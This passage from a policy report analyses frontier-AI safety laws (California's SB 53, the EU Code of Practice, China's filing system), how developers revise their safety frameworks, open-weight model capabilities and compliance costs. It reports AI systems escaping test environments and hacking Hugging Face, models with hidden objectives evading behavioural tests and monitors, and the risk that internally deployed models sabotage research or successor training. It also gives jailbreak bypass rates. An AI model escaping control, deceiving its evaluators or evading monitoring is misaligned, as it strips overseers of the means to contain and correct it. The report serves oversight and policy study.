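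| Nothing that identified the change | 118 | 30% |

The strict measure of silent revision, which includes partly announced changes, is 64%. The lenient measure, which counts only changes that the account didn't identify at all, is 30%. A reader of these accounts would often learn that a company had revised its security rules but not that it had relaxed one of them.

Companies were less open about weakening commitments than about strengthening them. On the strict measure, they were silent about 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient measure, the figures were close, at 33% and 30%. Companies were therefore about as likely to mention the general subject of a change in either case, but less likely to make clear that they were weakening a commitment than that they were strengthening one. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive, since the staff who write a change log may simply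 be keener to describe what they have added.

A serious weakness of the method is that no human coded the documents independently of Zhu. Anthropic's Claude models helped with the first round of coding and did all the repeat coding, and Zhu settled the disagreements. The models agreed closely on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but much less on whether a company had announced it. On that question, agreement in a test sample fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

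When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The finding that most changes to existing commitments were weakenings is therefore fairly secure, but the estimate that 30% went entirely unmentioned depends heavily on what the coder counts as a mention.

### Did California's law change the revisions?

Zhu also compared revisions published before SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026 with later ones. The share of changes that were silent on the strict measure rose from 60% to 67%, while the share of changes to existing commitments that weakened them fell from 78% to 72%. Neither shift is strong evidence of an effect, partly because the two groups include different companies. OpenAI appears only in the earlier group, and Meta, Microsoft and the South Korean company Naver appear only in the later one.

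Three developers appear in both groups, and splitting Zhu's figures by developer shows no common trend.

| Developer | Silent changes before | Silent changes after | Weakenings before | Weakenings after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 56% | 67% | 82% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind | 75% | 48% | 74% | 38% |
| xAI | No account | No account | 59% | 71% |

Anthropic's figures got worse and Google DeepMind's improved. xAI published no account of its revisions in either period. Each developer's later figures come from a single revision, so that revision's purpose could explain the difference. In version 3.0, for example, Anthropic dropped a set of promises to pause on its own, explaining at length that it wanted commitments it could keep without the rest of the industry.

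The comparison may also miss the documents that matter most under the law. Anthropic now publishes a compliance framework alongside its older safety policy, and the framework's promise to justify revisions follows SB 53 almost word for word. OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 and kept its older Preparedness Framework. Zhu traced revisions of the older policies, so the figures would not show any effect of the law on the compliance documents.

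Anthropic describes four versions of its compliance framework, from December 2025 to July 2026, in the framework's change log, but it has withdrawn the first three from its website. Outsiders can therefore read what Anthropic reports changing but can't easily compare the texts.

In one case, regulation seems to have lowered a voluntary standard. Microsoft had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, explaining that it was aligning the schedule with its regulatory obligations. Yearly discussions may be enough, but Microsoft had promised more than the law required and then reduced its promise to match. Economic models of minimum standards usually assume that firms already above the floor stay there or move higher.

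Zhu proposes that the law require developers to list every material change and its direction. A marked-up copy showing all edits would meet most of this requirement. For one small Anthropic revision, the marked-up copy showed all five material changes, while the prose accounts published with it failed to identify two of them on the strict measure. Such a copy takes almost no effort to produce, but it doesn't show which edits matter, so a developer could still bury an important change among trivial ones.

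### What outsiders can verify

Comparing documents does not show whether a developer's safety claims are true. In October 2026, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of Anthropic's report on the risks from its models. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend.

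METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Any safety floor based on publication has this problem, since companies have good reasons to withhold some details and readers can't tell whether those details would reassure them. Illinois's auditors will see unredacted documents, but the law won't require them to assess, as METR did, whether the developer's conclusion was justified.

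Better access would not settle every question. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) argues that tests of a model's behaviour cannot prove that it has no hidden objective. A model that conceals an objective throughout a test produces the same results as a model that has none. A developer can therefore satisfy a statute with honest documents and test results that leave the most important claim unproven.

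They propose giving outside evaluators access to a model's internal workings. One promising tool is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to recognise patterns in a model's internal activity. In research they cite, probes caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses in realistic scenarios while wrongly flagging 1% of honest ones. Even that error rate could overwhelm an investigator with false alarms. If one response in a thousand is deceptive, a probe that catches 97% of deceptive responses would raise about ten false alarms for each one it catches.

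Seth and Sankarapu criticise California because SB 53 keeps SB 1047's concern with catastrophic risk but drops the means of verification, including third-party safety assessments. They overstate the retreat when they list civil penalties among the losses, since SB 53 has its own. The law requires developers to describe how they assess the risk that their models have hidden objectives. It doesn't require them to prove that there are none, though a reader could easily mistake the description for proof.

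### The Hugging Face break-in and SB 53

In July 2026, OpenAI models got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a model-sharing platform. Legislators had written SB 53 partly to address loss of control, but the state said the incident did not meet the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*).

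The statute's definitions make this result unsurprising. A break-in that injures nobody and does less than $1 billion in damage is reportable only in narrow cases where the model deceived its developer, even if the break-in shows that the developer can't contain its models.

This threshold is poorly placed if the state wants early warning. Airlines report near misses because the same fault might cause a crash next time. SB 53 mostly requires reports only after serious harm, although near misses are the only incidents that will be common enough to learn from. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, told Pho that Governor Newsom should have signed the stricter SB 1047 instead. In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*.

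### A complaint about missing risk tiers

The clearest accusation under SB 53 concerns paperwork. In September the Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law at least three times (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*).

In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promised to give each new model a separate risk tier, from one to three, for cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, the full GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra without publishing a tier for any of them.

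OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it described as the foundation of its approach. It rated Astra "critical" for cyber risk, the highest level. OpenAI said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. But the Midas Project pointed out that the Preparedness Framework does not assess loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face incident had just demonstrated.

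If OpenAI did the assessments and only failed to publish the tiers, the lapse is minor. If it never assessed loss of control, it skipped a step it had told the public it would take. The published documents don't show which happened. The attorney general could find out, but the penalty for three violations would be at most $3 million.

This dispute still shows an advantage of SB 53 over New York City's hiring law. Because OpenAI's promise was specific, Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, could identify a possible breach by comparing it with the company's release documents.

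### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state had begun investigating after the Hugging Face attack, according to *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026). The suit alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions.

The state didn't need a safety floor to bring this case, because it sued under general laws. The caption of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law, neither of which was written for AI, and does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful" business practices, so a breach of another statute, potentially including SB 53, can support a claim under it.

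General law also offers remedies that suit the problem better than a capped fine. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The state is also seeking $2,500 per violation from each defendant found responsible (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*).

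That penalty would depend on how the court counts violations. A single defendant would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled customers.

According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored earlier signs of escape, and that it learned of the Hugging Face attack only when Hugging Face told it. No court has tested these claims yet. If the figure is right, the public learned of it through an investigation with subpoenas, not through the reports that SB 53 requires.

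The state also accuses OpenAI of resisting its investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. The company said it had published a detailed technical report and a separate independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for disclosing misaligned behaviour. It also said it had engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and would continue to.

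The case weakens the argument that developers would face no legal consequences without a safety floor, but it also shows why a floor might still be useful. A nuisance suit usually begins after something has gone wrong and can take years, whereas a process duty applies before any harm occurs. The state also alleges that OpenAI broke its own policies and gave false assurances, and such claims are easier to bring when a law has forced the company to put its promises in writing.

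### The case for disclosure laws

Defenders of SB 53 see its modest demands as a first stage. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), written by a large group convened by the Carnegie Endowment, argues that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act early, but people may suffer serious harm if they wait for proof. A disclosure law lets developers design their own precautions while the government collects the evidence it needs to write better rules later. Several contributors have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the state office that receives incident reports, so they know the subject well but aren't all disinterested.

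This defence has some support. Researchers have used published frameworks to find industry-wide weaknesses, the Midas Project has used them to challenge a release, and New York and Illinois have built on California's text. The attorney general's office is also hiring more in-house AI experts, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, and it will need them to judge whether a developer's evidence is sound.

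A law meant to gather evidence should capture the evidence that matters most, but SB 53's reporting threshold excluded the year's best-known loss-of-control incident. Ziosi and colleagues recommend that California make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and strengthen independent evaluation. If legislators don't use what they learn, the policy will never go beyond gathering evidence.

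### Europe's code of practice

The European Union also relies on frameworks that developers write, but its regulator receives more information about them. Companies that sign the safety chapter of the Code of Practice must reassess their framework at least every twelve months and send each update to the AI Office within five business days, with a change log explaining how and why the framework changed. The AI Office therefore already has the information it would need to repeat Zhu's comparison for every signatory.

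Most leading Western developers, including Microsoft, signed the whole of the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, but xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. Meta must still comply with the Act and show its compliance in some other way.

Whether a company signed the Code does not reliably predict how it revised its commitments. In Zhu's data, Meta, which did not sign, added 57 commitments in its 2026 revision, more than any other revision added, and fewer than half of its changes to existing commitments weakened them. Anthropic signed, but 93% of the changes to existing commitments in version 3.0 of its framework weakened them. Meta may have had more room to improve, and it may have needed to add commitments to satisfy the Act.

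xAI's revision of June 2026 is a possible example of symbolic compliance. The old version set a numerical limit for release, which was that a model must be dishonest less than half the time on a test called MASK. The new version instead promises "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security. This sounds more rigorous and uses the AI Act's own vocabulary, but an outsider can no longer check it against a number. The old limit was a very lenient one, so little safety may have been lost.

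The Commission has been able to fine developers only since August 2026, so it is too early to tell whether the threat of fines changes how they test or secure their models. The Commission can also demand documents and access to models, so it may eventually learn things that readers of published frameworks can't.

### China's filing system

China's rules come closest to licensing. Since August 2023, companies have had to complete a security assessment and file with the internet regulator if they offer the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. This covers most general chatbots. In practice, officials test the service, and the company can't launch it publicly until they accept the filing.

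The system uses numerical pass marks, unlike the American and European laws. Under a technical standard issued in February 2024, a developer must test its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a larger bank, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set that it should answer. The upper limit on refusals is sensible because without it a developer could pass by making the model refuse almost everything.

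The system delayed some products but did not close the market. Baidu demonstrated its Ernie chatbot in March 2023 but could not open it to the general public until the end of August. By March 2025, the regulator had accepted filings for 346 services. Many companies can evidently compete under a licensing requirement when the tests are cheap and officials approve most applicants, although that count excludes companies that gave up or never applied.

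The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, tested models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek in 2025. When testers used a common technique for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. DeepSeek's models also repeated misleading Chinese government narratives about four times as often as the American models.

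One would expect that pattern from a filing system whose tests concentrate on forbidden content, with politics listed first. Developers work towards the tests that decide whether they can launch, and resistance to determined misuse was not central to those tests. The comparison can't prove that the filing system caused the pattern, because DeepSeek differs from its American rivals in many other ways and the testers work for a rival government. The testers also ran downloaded copies of the models, without any filters that DeepSeek adds to the service it filed with the regulator.

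## AI development that the floors do not reach

The American safety floors do little to constrain DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals, which publish most of the strongest open-weight models. The floors also wholly or partly exclude small developers, companies that adapt other people's models, and developers' own use of unreleased models. This activity limits what a floor can achieve, but only the part that grew because of the floor counts as displacement.

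### Capable developers with little revenue

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released it in June 2026. Z.ai's revenue in 2025 was $105 million, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Even if California's law applied to Z.ai, the company would be exempt from the strictest duties, which start at $500 million in revenue. Its revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at that pace it would reach $500 million in 2028. Investors already valued the company at $65 billion in July.

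Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, may also fall below the computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, or word fragment, of text, so a model that used all 320 billion parameters for every token would need about 52 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Many recent models use only a fraction of their parameters at once and would need far more. This estimate is rough because it excludes reinforcement learning after the main training run, which adds to the total.

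Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that training compute is becoming a worse proxy for danger. OpenAI's small o1-mini model beat many larger ones at mathematics and coding in 2024, although its training almost certainly used less compute than the threshold. Such models also do better on many tasks when they use more compute to answer, which a training threshold does not count.

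### How far open-weight models trail

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available proprietary model first matched each open-weight model's score on a general index. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

Most other estimates are longer. Britain's AI Security Institute put the lag in hacking skill at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). The research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October, although some of its scores rest on only a few tests (Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*).

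| Measured by | When | Open-weight model | Skill | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| UK AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Cyber | 4–7 months |
| Mantell and Stewart | October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber | 6–7 months |
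| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General | 3 months |

The estimates differ partly because they come from different tests, and partly because a lag grows every day until the next release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind a month later, although the model hadn't changed.

A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. But Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. An attacker who can keep trying doesn't need a reliable model, since ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each have a 65% chance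 of at least one success. Real networks are harder targets, because the simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

### What safety tests have found

GLM-5.2's safety results were mixed. CAISI found that it refused most openly malicious hacking requests, and that no publicly known attack could hijack it while it worked as an agent. It answered fewer sensitive biology questions than other Chinese models, but many more than the American models. When requests were not openly malicious, it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working software attack. UK AISI and CAISI found that Kimi K3's safeguards also did not stop it from attempting offensive hacking.

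GLM-5.3 raised more concern. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that it could build complete software attacks by itself and that simple techniques got past its safeguards in at least 64% of simulated attempts. They work for Anthropic, a competitor, but other testers also found the model unusually capable. According to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026), the security firm Irregular saw it complete three of 13 complex attack scenarios at least once, which was Irregular's best result for an open model but still behind the leading models. Irregular also saw it repeatedly ignore instructions in separate tests.

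Z.ai took some precautions with GLM-5.3 that no American law required. It warned that the model was good at finding and exploiting security flaws, and held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). It then published the weights under a licence that lets anyone modify and share them, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their most cyber-capable models.

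Refusal tests matter less for open-weight models than for others, because a user who runs a private copy can get round the safeguards. The developer can't monitor or ban such a user, or withdraw the model. This is true even of developers that a floor covers. Amazon, for example, could be required to test an open-weight model before release, but would still have no control over the copies afterwards.

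Some of the harm has already happened. In September and October 2026 an attacker broke into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions, reportedly using a Chinese open-source hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) described the attack in a joint report with the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party.

### Adapted and renamed models

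The same investigation covered American companies that build on Chinese models, and sought documents and briefings from Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. A company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and put it into a product without disclosing its origin. The House Homeland Security Committee concluded that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is hard to track.

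Public rankings give only a rough idea of the scale. ChinaTechNews.com's *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 was among the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that offers more than 400 models. Customers choose OpenRouter to switch easily between models, so they may use Chinese models more than other companies do. The ranking also leaves out private copies, which send no traffic through OpenRouter.

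The floors mostly do not cover companies that adapt existing models. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one only if the modification uses more than about a third of the original training compute. Few companies that adapt a chatbot for customer service will come close to that threshold. But they can make a model more capable without much training by connecting it to tools or other models. Ball and Ramakrishnan note that capabilities and risks increasingly come from the software around a model.

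### Models in use before release

Unreleased models are the only part of this development that can be ahead of the public frontier. Developers usually have a new model working in-house before customers can buy it, so Raschka warns that companies may have reached the scores in his comparison before the public dates.

Developers increasingly use such models to build the next ones. Anthropic said that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development", and that staff using it were on average four times as productive. OpenAI's researchers used its Codex coding model to monitor and debug the training of later Codex models. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) give these examples in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* and warn that a model with hidden aims could distort safety research, plant weaknesses in code or corrupt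 its successor's training data. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security, and found several new vulnerabilities.

The laws only partly cover internal use. Europe's Code of Practice calls for developers to describe how they have used a model, including in building or testing other models, and SB 53 calls for regular risk summaries. Charnock and colleagues point out that neither specifies which facts a developer must give. A developer could report that its staff use a model for research without saying whether the model works unsupervised for minutes or days.

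Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report how long models work without human steering, what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews, and how much computing power goes to internal use. Some of these facts would help competitors, and news that one developer had shifted computing power to internal research might push others to do the same. They therefore suggest giving the sensitive details to regulators or trusted outsiders and publishing only summaries. These reports would help a regulator see a risk, but wouldn't by themselves require the developer to reduce it.

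### Has any of this grown because of a floor?

Open-weight models were close to the frontier before the American floors began. By Raschka's measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026. CAISI saw a growing number of Chinese companies at the open-weight frontier in November 2025, two months before SB 53 took effect. The British tests do suggest that the gap in hacking skill narrowed in 2026, but they compare one year with another without a control group, so they can't separate the effect of a law from other changes.

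Price is a better explanation for the popularity of Chinese models. UK AISI estimated that one long hacking test cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro at the developers' advertised prices. If a developer with $500 million in annual revenue spends $5 million a year to meet a floor and passes the whole cost on to customers, the floor accounts for about 85 cents of the $85, so abolishing it would leave nearly all of the price gap.

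The House Homeland Security Committee also attributes the adoption of Chinese models to low cost, easy customisation and performance near the frontier. It adds that Chinese state funds and subsidised computing power help developers sustain heavy losses, and that China's government has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence". The committee's evidence can explain why particular companies chose a Chinese model, but without a comparison group it can't show how many more would have chosen an American one if no floor existed.

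Safety measures could still drive some users away. A security researcher who can't get access to a restricted American model may turn to GLM-5.3. So far, this would mostly result from voluntary precautions, because none of the state laws required Anthropic or OpenAI to restrict access. Voluntary and mandatory precautions will become harder to tell apart as developers write such restrictions into frameworks that the law then enforces.

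Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that unclear rules on what counts toward a computing threshold, such as whether to include failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data, could also help developers stay just under it. They infer this from developers' incentives rather than from measurements. A cluster of models just below 10²⁶ operations would not prove it, because chip shortages can also keep a training run small. About 10% of the AI computing power delivered worldwide since 2022 has gone to China, compared with 72% to the United States, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Researchers would also have few cases to study, because only five to ten American companies are at the frontier.

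Examples of AI developers threatening to leave a jurisdiction are easier to find than examples of them leaving. In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive said the company might leave the European Union if it couldn't comply with the coming AI Act, according to a Reuters report cited in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025). OpenAI stayed, and moving its offices would have gained it little. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, and Britain had not regulated frontier development by mid-2025 (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, *From Turing to Tomorrow*, 2025), but Google still has to meet the European rules to sell its models in the EU.

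Companies have withheld products from Europe, but the best-known cases came before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025. In 2024 Meta excluded people and companies based in the EU from its licence for the Llama 3.2 models that could read images, after complaining of an unpredictable regulatory environment. At the time, it was in dispute with European regulators over training on users' posts. Apple delayed its AI features for European iPhones and blamed a competition law. These cases show that regulation can keep a product out of a market, but they are poor evidence about the effects of a safety floor.

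A floor that applies only at release, as the European Act's may, could also encourage developers to keep models in-house for longer. But developers would use new models internally even without such a floor, because this speeds up their research.

Researchers could better test whether the Act drove customers to uncovered models by comparing similar companies in Britain and the EU. If it did, use of those models should have grown faster in the EU than in Britain after August 2025. The comparison would still miss any change a developer made to a model it sells in both places. For now the evidence is consistent with little displacement, but none of these studies measures d, the break-even formula's term for the share of activity that moves because of the floor.

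Models that a floor doesn't cover reduce its benefit, even if the floor did nothing to bring them about. About five months after Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview, anyone could download GLM-5.3, a model with roughly similar hacking skills. Mantell and Stewart score it at 160, compared with 165 for Mythos Preview. Against this kind of misuse, a floor that makes covered developers hold back a capability mainly gives defenders time to find and repair weaknesses.

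### The argument about rivals abroad

Many opponents of floors worry more about who will lead in future than about the present gap. They argue that a floor slows developers at home but not their rivals abroad, who then take the lead, so that the most powerful models come from companies or governments that take less care. Vice President JD Vance warned in Paris in 2025 that excessive regulation could "kill a transformative industry", and that authoritarian governments were using AI to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance.

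Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, calls this reasoning the "Regulation Sacrifice" and disputes three assumptions behind it. The first is that deregulation can secure a lasting lead. Abiri replies that AI capabilities spread too quickly for that, and reports that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months. The second is that regulation slows innovation. He replies that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can encourage investment. The third is that a country becomes safer by racing ahead without safeguards. He argues that deregulation makes disinformation and cyberattacks easier in the near term, weakens barriers to biological weapons later, and could eventually lead countries to deploy systems they can't control.

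His first reply is only partly convincing. Any given capability does spread within months, but the leading American models have kept improving, so the United States has stayed several months ahead. His reply will not reassure someone who thinks a few months could be decisive.

The size of the delay therefore matters. With Raschka's lead of 93 days and a rival whose pace doesn't change, a floor that adds two weeks to every release would permanently cut the lead to 79 days. A floor that makes developers progress 5% more slowly would shorten the lead by about 18 days each year and eliminate it in about five years. A four-month licensing process would eliminate it at once. The argument about rivals is much stronger against slow licensing than against the existing American laws, which don't delay releases.

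The rival's pace may also depend on the leader's. The House Homeland Security Committee found that major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to collect answers from American models and copy their abilities. If their progress depends on this copying, slower progress in America would slow them too, and better security would lengthen the American lead. Securing model weights, which SB 53 covers, wouldn't be enough to stop the copying, because it doesn't require access to the weights.

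Abiri's second reply relies partly on research into environmental rules. That research may understate the risk for AI, because AI customers can switch suppliers far more easily than a steelworks can move. His third reply is more persuasive about accidents and loss of control at home than about misuse of foreign models. A domestic floor can reduce the chance that an American model escapes its developer's control, whatever China does, but Z.ai can publish weights with or without that floor.

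### Ways to close the gaps

Policymakers have four main ways to extend a floor's reach, and each leaves something out.

| Uncovered activity | Cover whole companies | Conditions on market access | Controls on computing power | International agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-funded developers with little revenue | Yes | If they sell in the market | Large training runs | If the agreement covers them |
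| Foreign open-weight developers | Only with a local business | Hosted services, not private downloads | Slows them | If their government joins |
| Companies that adapt models | Mostly no | Yes | No | Probably not |
| Internal use before release | Yes | No | Partly | Yes, but hard to verify |
| Copies already downloaded | No | Business use only | Hardly | No |

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating whole companies, with duties that start once a company's yearly spending on AI research or computing power reaches a certain amount. This would remove the need to calculate how much computing power went into each model. It would also catch a well-funded developer that has few customers, or one whose best model needed little training. Because the duties would apply to all of the company's activities, they could cover internal use, protection of research secrets and sabotage by staff. But the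 proposal deliberately leaves out small developers, and it doesn't give an American state power over a company with no American business.

Conditions on market access work better against foreign developers that want customers. Ritchie and colleagues note that Britain lacks the EU's power to shape markets, so these conditions suit large markets best. A government could require companies to disclose which model underlies a product, and could bar them from using models whose developers don't meet the floor. These rules would cover hosted services and models that ordinary apps use under other names. They wouldn't stop a criminal from using a private copy, and legitimate users would lose access to models that are cheap, private and open to study.

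Such a rule is easier to apply before companies become dependent on the product. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, Congress funded a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese telecoms equipment years after its first warnings. Replacing an AI model can also take months, and a company must first find out where it uses one.

Controls on computing power can reach developers that have no wish to sell abroad, because advanced training needs large numbers of scarce chips. They may already have slowed China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reported that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind under pressure from export controls and a crackdown on copying. But Z.ai developed GLM-5.3 despite existing controls. In a controlled test by Epoch AI, the model built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each,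 Bogaart and colleagues report. Chip controls can delay the next such model but can do little to limit the use of GLM-5.3, because using a finished model takes far less computing power than training one.

Only an agreement that includes China would directly govern when Chinese developers publish weights. There is some basis for such an agreement, since the United States and China both signed the declaration from Britain's 2023 AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and China was among the countries that nominated experts to advise on the international report by Bengio and colleagues. These efforts produced statements and shared evidence but no binding duties.

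A narrow agreement might be easier to reach than a common safety law. Governments could agree on a level of hacking or biological capability above which developers must not publish weights, and have testers from several countries check models near that level. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer accepts the case for testing before publication, and Beijing, for its own reasons, has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Inspectors could test a model that a developer submits, but they would find it much harder to confirm that the developer isn't secretly using a more dangerous one.

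## Compliance costs, lobbying and expert opinion

The claim that a floor lets foreign rivals catch up depends on compliance being expensive. Most published estimates of the cost to leading developers are small, but they are based on outsiders' assumptions because no developer has published its own compliance costs.

### What compliance costs a leading developer

Nobody seems to have published an estimate of what SB 53 costs developers. The fiscal analysis prepared for the California Legislature lists costs to the state, such as enforcing the law's whistleblower protections.

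In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Rinehart (2025) asked leading chatbots to read New York's RAISE Act and estimate how many working hours it would require. Their estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours for the first year and from 280 to 1,600 for each later year. At $200 an hour, the highest first-year estimate would cost $562,000, or about 0.1% of revenue for a developer just above the $500 million threshold. Rinehart opposes the bill, so he had no obvious reason to make it look cheap. But the estimates are based on the June 2025 text, which required outside audits and banned "unreasonably" risky models. New York has since brought the law closer to California's, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*.

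Chatbots' estimates of compliance time are doubtful, and official estimates aren't much better. In *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025), Rinehart compared the two for a rule proposed under President Biden that would have required developers of the most advanced models to report quarterly to the Commerce Department. Officials expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across at most 15 companies, or 333 hours each. Three chatbots' estimates for the first year were 280, 380 and 1,140 hours per company. Rinehart concluded that official projections may be too optimistic, though one of the three chatbot estimates was below the official figure. The official figure of 333 hours also assumes that all 15 companies would report; if only five did, the same total would mean 1,000 hours each.

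The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the most detailed estimate of compliance costs for general-purpose models. The think tank, which favours stricter rules, based its estimate on the toughest draft of the European duties then under negotiation. It assumed that each model would need five extra staff for three to five months at San Francisco salaries, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. The total was about €0.8 million (1.34% of the investment) for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million (0.07%) for one trained with 10²⁶.

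Those percentages somewhat understate the relative cost of compliance, because The Future Society counted the full price of the chips, although a developer can use the same chips for many models. If only a tenth of the hardware cost is assigned to each model, the share for the largest rises to about 0.6%, which is still small. The smaller model's percentage is more sensitive to the assumptions, because The Future Society assumed that its developer pays €41 million in wages, half of what OpenAI paid its staff in 2022. A developer with a tenth of those wages and a tenth of the hardware cost would spend about €6 million on the model, and compliance would add 13%. Under the final Act, most such developers don't face the strictest duties, which normally apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

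| Estimate | Rule | Cost to one developer | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rinehart | RAISE Act, June 2025 text | 1,070–2,810 hours, then 280–1,600 a year | Asked chatbots |
| US officials | Proposed federal reporting rule | At least 333 hours a year | Agency's estimate |
| The Future Society | Draft EU duties | €0.8m–€1.4m per model | Staff time, interviews and costs in other industries |

Training costs far more than compliance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the training programme for a 2026 frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. If compliance stays near $1 million, it will make up a smaller share of total costs as training costs grow.

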